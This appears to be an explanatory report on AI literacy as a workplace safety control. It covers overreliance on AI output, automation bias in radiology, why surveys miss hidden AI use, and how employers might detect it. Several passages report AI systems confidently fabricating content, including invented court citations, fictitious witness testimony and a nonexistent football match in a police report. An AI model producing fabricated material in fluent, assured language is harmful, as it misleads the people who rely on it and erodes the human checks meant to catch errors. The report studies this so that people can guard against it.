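# AI literacy as a safety control: measuring hidden use, overreliance and miscalibrated trust beyond self-report

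## Why the user is often where an AI system fails

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill a person needs to use an AI system well, including judging when its output is wrong. It matters to employers because staff decide what to do with the output of many AI systems at work, such as a drafted letter, a marked spot on a scan or a proposed diagnosis. Organisations count on these staff to catch mistakes, and run courses to teach them how. Public policy also relies on this human check. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes human oversight as an important means of limiting harm from generative AI, and warns that users who accept too much of a system's output find it hard to spot and correct its mistakes.

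Users accept too much from AI systems, at least in publicly reported cases. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) used three language models to label 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. An incident counted as overreliance if all three models agreed that people had relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The yearly number of such incidents rose as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents over the decade to 2025. The database cannot show how often overreliance occurs per thousand uses. Estimating that rate requires measuring what users do, which depends on distinguishing a few terms.

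### Terms that are easy to confuse

AI literacy is something a person has, while a *safety control* is a measure for preventing or catching a harm, with an effect that someone can test. A cook may know that underdone chicken makes people ill, but the control is the rule that cooks check every bird with a thermometer before it leaves the kitchen. An inspector can test that rule by counting the underdone birds that go out with and without it. A course in AI literacy can also be a control, but someone has to test it by measuring its effect on errors, not attendance.

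*Trust* is a person's attitude towards a system, specifically how far they expect it to be right. *Reliance* is what the person does with the output, which an observer can see. A driver who is late for a train may follow the satnav down a road she suspects is closed because stopping to look at a map takes time. She relies on the satnav without trusting it much. Ibrahim and colleagues make the same distinction and point out that wanting to save time or reduce workload can change reliance regardless of how much a person trusts the system.

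*Overreliance* means accepting output that is wrong, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept. *Underreliance* means rejecting output that is right, and its rate is the share of right outputs that people reject. A writer who lets a spell-checker turn a colleague's surname into a vegetable has overrelied on it. If he then refuses its correct spelling of "accommodate", he has underrelied on it, perhaps in the same paragraph. Neither rate can stand in for the other, since each has its own denominator:

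| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

*Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with the system's actual reliability on the task at hand. People tend to confuse it with high trust or with healthy scepticism. Someone who plans a picnic around tomorrow's weather forecast but gives little weight to the forecast for two weeks away has roughly calibrated trust in forecasts. Someone who believes both forecasts equally, or believes neither, has miscalibrated trust.

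*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. It is one cause of overreliance, which is the act of accepting a wrong output. Suppose a supermarket till shows a wrong total. A shopper who adds up the prices and gets a lower figure, but pays the till's total because she assumes the machine is right, shows automation bias. Another shopper adds up the prices carefully, makes a mistake that happens to match the till's, and pays. This is also overreliance, because she accepted a wrong total, but automation bias didn't cause it.

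All this assumes that an output is either right or wrong, but text from a language model is often partly right and partly wrong. A letter may have the correct policy number, the correct tone and the wrong deadline for appeal. Anyone measuring reliance therefore has to decide beforehand which faults make a draft wrong. An overreliance rate can also be unfair to users, because it counts every error they accept, including those that were sensible to accept. Passi and colleagues take up an example from Fok and Weld, in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time. When in doubt, that person is sensible to accept the system's answer, even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong.

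### From a wrong output to a harm

A wrong output hurts nobody while it sits on a screen. It has to get past the user, and then past whatever checks come after the user. For a firm that sends letters, the number that go out wrong is a product:

bad letters sent = drafts × share wrong × share of the wrong ones that users accept × share of those that later checks miss

A hypothetical insurer's 200 claims staff send 10,000 AI-drafted letters a month. 5% of the drafts (500) are wrong, and staff accept 40% of those (200). A later check, such as a team leader's review, catches half of the wrong drafts that staff accepted, and the other 100 reach claimants.

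Now the insurer buys a better model and the error rate halves. If nothing else changed, the number of bad letters would halve too. But if staff see that the drafts have improved, read them less closely and come to accept 80% of the wrong ones, the whole gain disappears:

| Invented insurer, per month | Wrong drafts | Accepted by staff | Sent after later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong, 40% accepted | 500 | 200 | 100 |
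| 2.5% wrong, 40% accepted | 250 | 100 | 50 |
| 2.5% wrong, 80% accepted | 250 | 200 | 100 |
| 5% wrong, 20% accepted | 500 | 100 | 50 |

The bottom row shows why users are worth studying. Halving the share of errors that staff accept does as much good as halving the number of errors the system makes, and it may cost less.

The offset has a limit, because users cannot accept more than all of the wrong drafts. If team leaders still caught half of the errors, an error rate of 2% would produce 100 bad letters even if staff approved every draft unread (10,000 × 2% × 100% × 50%). Below 2%, the invented insurer would send fewer bad letters than at the start, however careless its staff became. With no checking by staff or team leaders, the model's error rate would have to fall to 1%, a fifth of the original rate, for the insurer to be no worse off than at the start.

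Each share in the product also depends on the step before it. The later check in the example catches half of the errors *that staff have already accepted*, which are likely to be harder to spot. A team leader who finds 70% of all wrong drafts in a test may find far fewer among those a claims handler has already accepted, since the same fluent wording can mislead both people. Multiplying catch rates as though the checks were independent therefore makes a process look safer than it is.

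### How far specialists follow wrong advice

The 80% in the example is invented, but specialists came close to it in a 2023 experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, the standard classification of breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

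The readers fell into three groups by experience. The group sizes come from the publisher's press release, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
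| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that watched its readers only on those cases would have concluded that experience makes no difference. On the 12 wrong suggestions, the average inexperienced reader rated between two and three mammograms correctly, while the average reader in the most experienced group rated between five and six correctly. Inexperienced readers were also swayed more when the suggested category was too high. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, against 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced.

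These figures compare cases with right and wrong advice, not readers with and without advice, so they do not show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have got right alone. A reader can also miss the correct category without copying the suggestion, so readers accepted at most about 80% of the wrong suggestions in the inexperienced group and 55% in the very experienced one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the readings, and that an error rate of 12 in 40 far exceeds that of systems in clinical use. Sánchez takes the experiment as good evidence that radiologists are susceptible, but not as an estimate of the effect's size in routine screening. That seems right, although readers had many chances to grow suspicious of suggestions that were wrong nearly a third of the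 time, and most still went along with them.

Later studies fill some of the gaps. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI, using nine readers and 20 brain scans. On scans with a false AI finding, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's mark. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without AI. Experience protected readers fully in this study but only partly in the mammography experiment, though with so few readers neither result is conclusive.

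An AI system can also mislead users by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service looked at cancers the AI had missed. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. "Wrong outputs" in the product above must therefore include warnings the system should have given but didn't.

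This evidence doesn't justify distrusting every AI suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice pushed their accuracy below their baseline. Both results came from the same readiness to follow advice. That readiness isn't specific to AI. In an experiment cited by Sánchez, physicians did about equally badly with the same wrong advice whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

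### Why checking fails

Users miss errors partly because of how the output reads. When a colleague writes a careless letter, the spelling and the facts often go wrong together, so readers learn to treat spelling mistakes as a warning of factual ones. Language models remove this warning because, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, they present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else. According to Passi and colleagues, users often treat the fluency, length and speed of a response as signs of its accuracy. Automation bias may therefore be worse with language models than with older software. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

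Checking also takes effort, more for some tasks than others. A radiologist can inspect a flagged region in moments, but a physician who receives a complete, well-written diagnosis has to do much the same reasoning as they would without it. In a trial of 50 physicians, the group with access to GPT-4, a model well behind those of 2026, had a median score of 76% on difficult written cases. The group without it had a median score of 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking may explain why access to the model helped so little. Perhaps the physicians could not tell when to believe it. The trial did not test that explanation, but it fits a pattern that Liu, Han and colleagues report from other work, in which users defer more readily to outputs that are harder to corroborate.

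Ibrahim and colleagues say that people have limited attention and may accept a model's output as it stands when a task demands more than they have. Deadlines reduce that attention further. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covered a Delaware case in which a brief contained legal authorities that AI had made up. The local lawyer, a natural last check before the court, said the filing had reached him at the last minute. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

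Rare errors make the problem worse because checking seems less worthwhile to the person who does it. At the invented insurer, each employee handles 50 drafts a month. At an error rate of 5%, an average of 2.5 of those are wrong. If comparing a draft with the claim file takes six minutes, checking every draft takes five hours a month, or two hours per error. If the model improves and the error rate falls to 2.5%, checking takes four hours per error. An employee who then accepts 80% of the wrong drafts will catch one about every four months, and in between every draft will seem fine, which builds trust in the system. The mammography experiment similarly began with ten correct suggestions, which Sánchez notes were there to establish the system's credibility.

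Finally, people check less when checking seems to be somebody else's job. A claims handler may rely on the team leader to catch mistakes, while the team leader assumes that the handler has read the file, so each approves letters because they trust the other to have checked. A British police force provided a well-documented example in 2025.

### Two incidents

In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, which advises the city council on sports events, decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a football match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had pressed for the ban. On 24 October the force gave the group a written report that mentioned a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United in November 2023, which never took place. A member of the force told the inspectorate of constabulary that the statement came from a search with Microsoft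 Copilot, an AI assistant. The head of the inspectorate set out the findings in a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026).

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of parliament, refers to evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody told the chief constable about it at first. That makes it hidden use, meaning AI use that a person does not disclose to those entitled to know. The chief constable told the committee on 6 January 2026 that the force did not use AI, and corrected this in writing six days later.

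The checks that should have followed the user's work failed. Cooke found that some material in the report had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing it. The committee thought the advisory group had not challenged the police enough, but understood why the group's members would not want to second-guess a partner organisation. The elected police commissioner told the committee that the advisory group was accountable for the ban.

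The invented match cannot have caused the ban, because the group made its decision eight days before the report. But a police letter of 10 October, written before the decision, also contained some questionable claims that the committee traced to an AI search. Both Cooke and the committee blame the one-sided picture of the supporters on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Copilot supplied some false material to people who were ready to believe it. In August 2026 the IOPC, which investigates complaints against the police in England and Wales, said that it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member, though an investigation is not a finding against any of them.

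In the other incident, the user worked alone and his part is clearer. A defence lawyer in New Mexico, appealing against a client's murder conviction, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials. He told the court he had presumed it would generate "a bulletproof summary". His brief contained made-up police testimony from witnesses who did not exist. The state's Supreme Court held him in contempt for failing to verify the filing and fined him $5,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters story from September 2026. The lawyer said he had not understood how far AI could make up facts. One judge found that hard to believe because the problem is so often in the news.

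If his account is true, this was a plain failure of AI literacy, and searching the transcript for the witnesses' names would probably have exposed the error. The police case is less simple because the people involved did not know that AI had produced the claim. They lacked the habit of asking where a claim came from.

Neither case is isolated. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on invented AI content, and it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026 (Vaquill, 2026). Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 decisions in American cases involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 between January and early October 2026. This rise does not prove that the average lawyer has become less careful, because the count would also grow if more lawyers used AI or more judges looked for signs of it. The count also omits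 false citations that opponents and judges did not notice.

### Does this blame users for bad design?

One objection to the whole approach is that it places too little blame on the makers and buyers of bad tools. If a system states falsehoods in a confident tone and puts a large "approve" button underneath, it seems unjust to call the result a user error. Ibrahim and colleagues list several causes of overreliance that support this view, including systems that cannot reliably estimate their own uncertainty, interfaces without friction, and organisations that treat AI as an authority.

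Some failures are impossible for any user to detect. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and ran in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw these alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have worked out either figure. The hospitals needed to test the product, because a course in AI literacy would not have helped the clinicians.

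The objection is right about blame, but it doesn't invalidate the measurement. Recording that a user accepted an error shows where the error got through, but the cause may well be the screen, the workload or the contract with the supplier. The share of wrong outputs that users accept depends on both the person and the tool, so designers can change it. In one study that Passi and colleagues summarise, users who saw relevant background facts beside an AI answer agreed with wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for users who didn't see them. An employer that never measures this share cannot tell when a tool's design is misleading its staff, and will keep responding with training courses.

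Design changes need testing as well, because some are ineffective or even harmful. In a study where people researched cars, highlighting the words a model was least certain about more than doubled users' accuracy. The same kind of highlighting brought no significant gain in a study with programmers. Passi and colleagues warn that explanations can backfire, because users find them convincing even when they contain fabrications.

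Still, where there is a choice, safety engineers try design changes first. Their usual ranking, the hierarchy of controls, puts removing a hazard first, then replacing it with something less dangerous, then adding a technical barrier. Rules and training come next, above only protective equipment. Training depends on what a person remembers and does each time. It fades, it is lost when an employee leaves, and it is weakest when people are tired or in a hurry, which is when they most need it. A design change, once in place, works for everybody. If the invented insurer copied the payout figure into each letter straight from its claims database, the model could no longer get that figure wrong. Claims handlers would not have to notice anything, whereas a course on checking payout figures would have to work 10,000 times a month. Rules and training have also fallen short in the courts. Pfefferkorn,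 writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, observes that invented citations keep appearing despite standing orders, formal ethics opinions and courses for lawyers. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, consider software that would check the citations itself, which could cover filings by lawyers who had never attended a course.

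## Why surveys and self-assessment miss the problem

People conceal some of what they do with AI, forget some of it, and misjudge how well they do it. A questionnaire on how often staff use AI, how far they trust it and how good they are at spotting its mistakes is the cheapest way for an employer to find out, but the answers will contain these errors. Promising anonymity may make people more candid, but it can't improve their memory. And a claims handler who never noticed that a letter she approved was wrong can't report the mistake, however honest she is and however good her memory.

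### People conceal their use

Staff have a reason to keep quiet about using AI. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty For Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, which found that people who use AI at work expect others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others do. In the first experiment, described in PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard, and rated how managers and colleagues would see them. A conference poster by Reif (2024) describes two more. In one, 1,203 people judged employees who had help from AI, help from elsewhere or no help. The other, with 1,746 people, examined how managers choose between job candidates who use AI and those who don't. These experiments establish a motive for hiding AI use,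 but they did not observe anyone hiding it.

Survey estimates of AI use have differed by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. This prompted Ling, Kale and Imas to ask 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers in *Underreporting of AI use*, on the theory that people will say of others what they won't say of themselves. About 60% admitted using AI themselves, while the figure for other people was almost 90%, Imas said on the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI*. The most common answer for their own use was zero to one day a week, and the median answer for others was four to five days. Kale, quoted in The Hechinger Report, thinks students fear that their peers will consider them incapable or dishonest.

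That reading of the gap is plausible, but KQED points out that the students may have been under-reporting their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both. A student who keeps reading about widespread AI cheating could answer honestly about herself and still greatly overestimate how much her classmates cheat.

A badly worded question can also make concealment hard to see. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a survey of eleven teams in a software organisation, included a question about the AI policy that offered the answer "Yes, and follows it" but no separate answer for people who knew the policy and ignored it. The interviewer was a member of staff, which may have affected what colleagues were willing to say.

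### Asking without learning who did it

A *list experiment* lets people admit to something without identifying themselves as having done it. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) traces the method to a 1979 proposal by Raghavarao and Federer. Suppose the invented insurer wants to know how many of its 200 claims staff use AI tools on claims without recording it. It splits them at random into two groups of 100. Each person in one group sees three harmless statements, such as "I ate lunch at my desk yesterday", and reports how many are true, but not which ones. The other group does the same with those three statements and a fourth: "In the past month I used an AI tool on a claim and did not record it."

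| Number of true statements (invented) | People shown three | People shown four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 14 |
| 1 | 50 | 41 |
| 2 | 26 | 32 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | – | 1 |
| Average per person | 1.20 | 1.45 |

Because the lists were assigned at random, the harmless statements should be true about equally often in both groups. The extra 0.25 in the second group's average must come from the fourth statement, so about 25% of the staff, or 50 people, use AI without recording it, though the insurer cannot tell which people they are.

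The one exception in the table is the person who answered "four", who has admitted to everything on the list, including the unrecorded AI use. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022), which used the same method, warns that a list with too few statements exposes more people in this way, while a longer list is harder to remember and makes the estimate noisier. A good list mixes statements that are true of most people with others that are true of hardly anyone. The method also assumes, as *Hidden Topics* (2026) explains, that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the others and that people report the total truthfully. Someone who distrusts the survey enough can still leave the sensitive statement out of her count.

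This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 100 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the insurer's estimate is about 24 percentage points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from almost nobody to almost half the staff. A *double list* reduces the margin by using each person in both comparisons. Everyone answers two different lists, and the sensitive statement appears in the first list for half of them and in the second for the rest. That would cut the insurer's margin to about 17 points, which is still too wide to be much use. List experiments suit a large company or a whole profession, not a department of 200.

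Two studies used list experiments to ask about AI use and reached different results. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) found that cheating with AI was almost three times as common among Vietnamese undergraduates as their direct answers suggested. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,500 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Of the 504 asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. A double list experiment with the other 1,996 gave an estimate of 14.2% (95% interval 9.7% to 18.7%), and the difference from the direct answers was not statistically significant.

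The two studies asked about different things, which probably explains much of this. Nguyen and Goto asked students about cheating, whereas the statement on Prolific covered any help from AI, including help that a study allowed. A manager who asks staff about unapproved tools is asking something closer to what Nguyen and Goto asked in Vietnam.

### People forget what they did

Sehgal and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them by time to 712,930 submissions those workers had made on Prolific. They found that 68.4% of the workers had received help from ChatGPT with a study at least once. Their Prolific survey alone would have looked reassuring, because direct and indirect questions gave much the same answer.

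These workers were not the people who took the survey, so the figures need some adjustment. In a follow-up, 63.4% of survey respondents said they used ChatGPT weekly. If 68.4% of those weekly users had used it on a study, and nobody else had, the share for the whole sample would be about 43%, three times the list experiment's estimate.

Forgetting probably explains some of the gap. The average worker in the matched group had made about 1,750 submissions, and ChatGPT had helped with 1% of all submissions. Without the heaviest 5% of users, the average was six or seven occasions per person over up to three years. Workers could easily forget these, or not think of a quick question to a chatbot as help. A list experiment makes it safer for people to report use they want to hide, but it can't detect use they don't remember.

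Still, 43% is probably too high. The matched workers were established ChatGPT users who had agreed to share their chat histories. An AI model also classified which chats counted as help, and a single error is enough to move a worker from "never" to "at least once". The lead author checked 100 submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88.

People report their AI use more accurately when asked a plain question about one specific task. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) allowed one group of students to use AI for a learning task and compared what the students reported with the logs of the ChatGPT accounts they had been given. Permission raised AI use by 65.9 percentage points according to the logs and by 60.9 points according to the students. Students were less reliable about what they had used it for. Explaining concepts was the most common use in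 both records, but students mentioned drafting (17%) and editing (14%) less often than the logs showed. Students would be most embarrassed about having a chatbot write the text, so the gap may reflect concealment as much as forgetting.

Over longer periods, people can badly misremember what they use AI for. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's accounts of their AI use with their donated chat histories, sorted by the role the AI played. Participants ranked "deliberator", in which the AI helps someone think a question through, second among their uses, but it came second to last in the chats. "Decision-maker" came third in their accounts and first in the chats. When participants put one of the more modest roles among their top three, it was among the bottom three in their chats 40% of the time. An employer who asks staff whether they use AI "to support my own judgement" should expect them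 to make the same flattering error.

### People misjudge how well they did

Overreliance is harder for surveys to measure, because people who accept a wrong output usually believe it is right and so cannot report the error. They can only give a general impression of their own performance, and such impressions are unreliable.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. On average, participants thought they had solved 16.5 problems but had solved 13.0. An earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI had averaged 9.5, so ChatGPT helped, although participants scored slightly below the 13.7 it averaged on its own. Their confidence was a poor guide to their mistakes, averaging 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77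 for wrong ones.

The second experiment in the same paper is evidence against AI causing the overconfidence. The researchers promised participants a bonus for judging their own scores accurately and had one group work without AI.

| Second experiment | Estimated score (of 20) | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

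People overestimated themselves by almost exactly the same amount with or without AI. The table supports the conclusion that people are bad at judging their own work and that AI does not correct this. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025), a news report on the published version, instead presents the result as a sign that AI distorts self-assessment. For an employer, either interpretation means that a claims handler's belief that she catches most errors is weak evidence that she does.

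Software developers in one trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects, where they knew the code well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). According to METR (2026), the developers' estimates were off by about 40 percentage points on average, which means they thought AI had made them roughly a fifth faster.

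The slowdown in the 2025 trial is a poor guide to how AI affects programmers today. In a second experiment, begun in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes the real gain was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them unaided. The 2025 trial is still good evidence that people can feel faster when they are working more slowly.

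People also misjudge how readily they will use AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked one group whether they would rather do various simple tasks alone or with AI, and gave another group the same tasks with a chatbot available. The first group chose AI for 33% of tasks, while the second used it for 47%. For five of the tasks, including adding 27 and 56, only about 2% on average said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% of those who did the tasks used it. In a further study, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. Because the researchers compared separate groups, they can't tell how far any one person misjudged their own behaviour, but the averages suggest that a manager who asks staff which tasks they would give to AI could underestimate how much they will use it.

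### Why a trust score does not predict reliance

Many surveys ask about trust instead of errors, on the assumption that people who trust a system too much will rely on it too much. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Twenty of these also collected ratings, such as trust, confidence or usefulness. The reviewers conclude that such ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately.

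Surveys can miss overreliance because a trust score rates a system as a whole, while overreliance depends on which outputs a person accepts. Imagine two claims handlers at an insurer who each receive 100 drafts, five of them wrong. Both rate their trust in the system at six out of seven, and both accept 95 drafts and reject five. The first rejects the five wrong drafts, while the second rejects five good ones and sends out all the errors. Their trust scores and acceptance rates are identical, but their overreliance rates, meaning the share of wrong drafts they accepted, are 0% and 100%.

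People sometimes trust a system mainly because it agrees with them, as Raees and Papangelis note. They can also distrust a system and still follow it, like the driver who doubted her satnav. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students who talked through their choices aloud complained that AI made things up, reasoned shallowly and was weak at mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. They found it socially easier to ask AI than a human expert. Their answers to a trust survey would have suggested healthy scepticism despite this reliance.

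Most of the experiments in the review used members of the public, and seven used simulated AI, so it remains uncertain how strongly trust is linked to reliance among professionals. An employer would have to check trust scores against behaviour before using them, and the behavioural data would already be the better measure.

### Rating your own literacy and taking a test

There are two kinds of AI literacy scale. In one, people rate themselves on statements such as "I can tell when an AI system's answer is wrong". In the other, they answer questions that have right answers, such as which sentence is false in an AI summary of a policy document they have been shown. Self-rated scales are quicker to write and easier to repeat, and they suit training departments that want to see scores rise after a course.

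In their first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues had participants rate themselves on a 31-item scale. The 110 people in the lowest-scoring group, who solved an average of 10.8 problems with ChatGPT's help, rated their ability to appraise AI critically at 5.02. The 22 people in the top group solved 16 and rated themselves at 5.05. Across all participants, self-rated technical understanding had almost no correlation with the score (−0.06) but a small positive one with overestimation (0.21). Both correlations were nearly the same among the people who used AI in the second experiment.

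This finding is the basis for the claim that people who know more about AI are worse at judging themselves. The effect is weak, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. Participants also rated their own understanding of AI, so high ratings may simply pick out people who think well of themselves in general. And everyone had the same chatbot, which narrowed the range of their scores and left less variation for any scale to predict. The result does not show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident, but it gives employers no reason to treat a high self-rating as a sign of skill. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a French school study, likewise found that self-ratings predicted neither how pupils handled AI nor their results.

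Tests with right answers don't depend on people's judgement of their own skill. Researchers at Monash University have built one, the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test, and found that university students overestimate their ability to use these systems, according to The Debrief's *Think Your Student Can Pass an AI Literacy Test?* However, a test measures what people can do when they know they are being checked. Full marks are a reason to think a claims handler could catch an error, but she may still approve a stack of drafts unread late on a Friday. Neither a test nor a survey can show whether she catches errors at work, because that requires evidence of her behaviour there.

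### What surveys are still good for

Surveys are better at finding out why people do things. A log may show that a claims handler pastes text from elsewhere into her letters, but not that the official tool is slow or that her team leader praises whoever clears the most claims. She can explain this in a survey if she believes her answer won't be used against her. Surveys can also reveal whether staff are ashamed of using AI or think the policy is absurd, which their employer needs to know before writing a stricter one.

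An admission of AI use is also worth following up, though some people tick boxes at random. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ended a paid online survey by asking participants whether they had used AI to fill it in, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. On the recruitment site MTurk, 38.8% said yes, and a check for copying and pasting had already flagged 89.5% of those. On Prolific, nobody said yes. When everyone answers "no", it may mean that nobody used AI or that those who did chose not to admit it.

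People answer more accurately when a question is about one recent event ("Did you use AI on the last letter you sent?") than when they have to estimate a frequency from events they half remember ("How often do you use AI in a typical month?"). METR, which surveyed 349 technical workers about AI in early 2026, recommends carefully defining the quantity being measured and asking managers, rather than the workers themselves, about productivity. Respondents' median estimates were that AI tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, which METR suspects is because they remembered the 2025 trial.

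Showing people a record of their own behaviour may also help. After participants in *LLMs as Oracles* saw charts of their chats, 19 of 52 said they intended to take fewer personal questions to AI. These intentions are also self-reported, so checking whether participants kept to them would require looking at their later chats.

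## Finding AI use that people do not disclose

People who hide or forget their AI use often leave traces of it in network logs, expense claims or the text they produce. Before choosing which of these sources to check, an employer should decide which uses staff have to disclose and then list the tools it has approved, because a log entry is hard to interpret without knowing whether the use was allowed. After choosing its sources, the employer has to estimate how much they miss and follow up on what it finds.

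### Deciding what to look for

Hidden use differs from unapproved use. Suppose the invented insurer requires staff to note in the claim file when they have used AI. If a claims handler drafts a letter with the official tool and leaves out the note, her use is hidden even though the tool is approved. Her colleague who tells the team leader about his own chatbot account is openly using an unapproved tool. A log of visits to AI websites could reveal the colleague's chatbot, but finding the handler's omission requires comparing the official tool's log with the claim files.

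Vague rules make either kind of use hard to count. Matsubara (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many medical journals require authors to disclose AI that helped to "create, review, revise, or edit" a manuscript, but not AI that checked grammar and spelling. An author who asks a chatbot to fix the grammar and gets back a shorter, clearer paragraph could reasonably put that use in either category.

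A better rule would list the tasks that require disclosure. The insurer could require a note whenever generative AI in any program writes, summarises, translates or assesses anything in a claim, and exempt spelling corrections. The note should name the tool and the task, because people who only have to make a general statement may copy an existing one. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reproduces a disclosure that appeared word for word in 95 papers submitted to the same conference.

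The list of approved tools needs similar detail, because the same chatbot may be acceptable under the company's contract but not through a personal account. The list also needs a category for tools that nobody has assessed yet. *Unmasking the Unseen*, by Kagan and Steinberger, recommends sorting tools into approved, unapproved and in review. They write for Cloudflare, a network company that sells software for finding unapproved AI use.

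### What each source records

| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Which AI services a person or device contacted, when, and how much data moved | Personal phones on mobile networks, and anything else outside the company's network |
| Sign-in logs | Who opened a tool with a work account | Personal accounts, and tools that need no account |
| Browser and device records | Pages visited, programs installed, sometimes text pasted into a chatbot | Devices that the employer does not manage |
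| Purchases | Subscriptions on company cards and expense claims | Free accounts, and those that staff pay for themselves |
| Activity logs of approved software | Use of built-in AI features, where the supplier logs it | Features without a log, and what people do with the output elsewhere |
| Statistical estimates from text | The rough share of AI-written text in a large collection | Who used AI, and any use that doesn't affect the wording |
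| Markers placed in documents | Signs that someone gave a particular document to a language model and used the answer | AI use that doesn't involve the marked document, or leaves no marker in the finished work |

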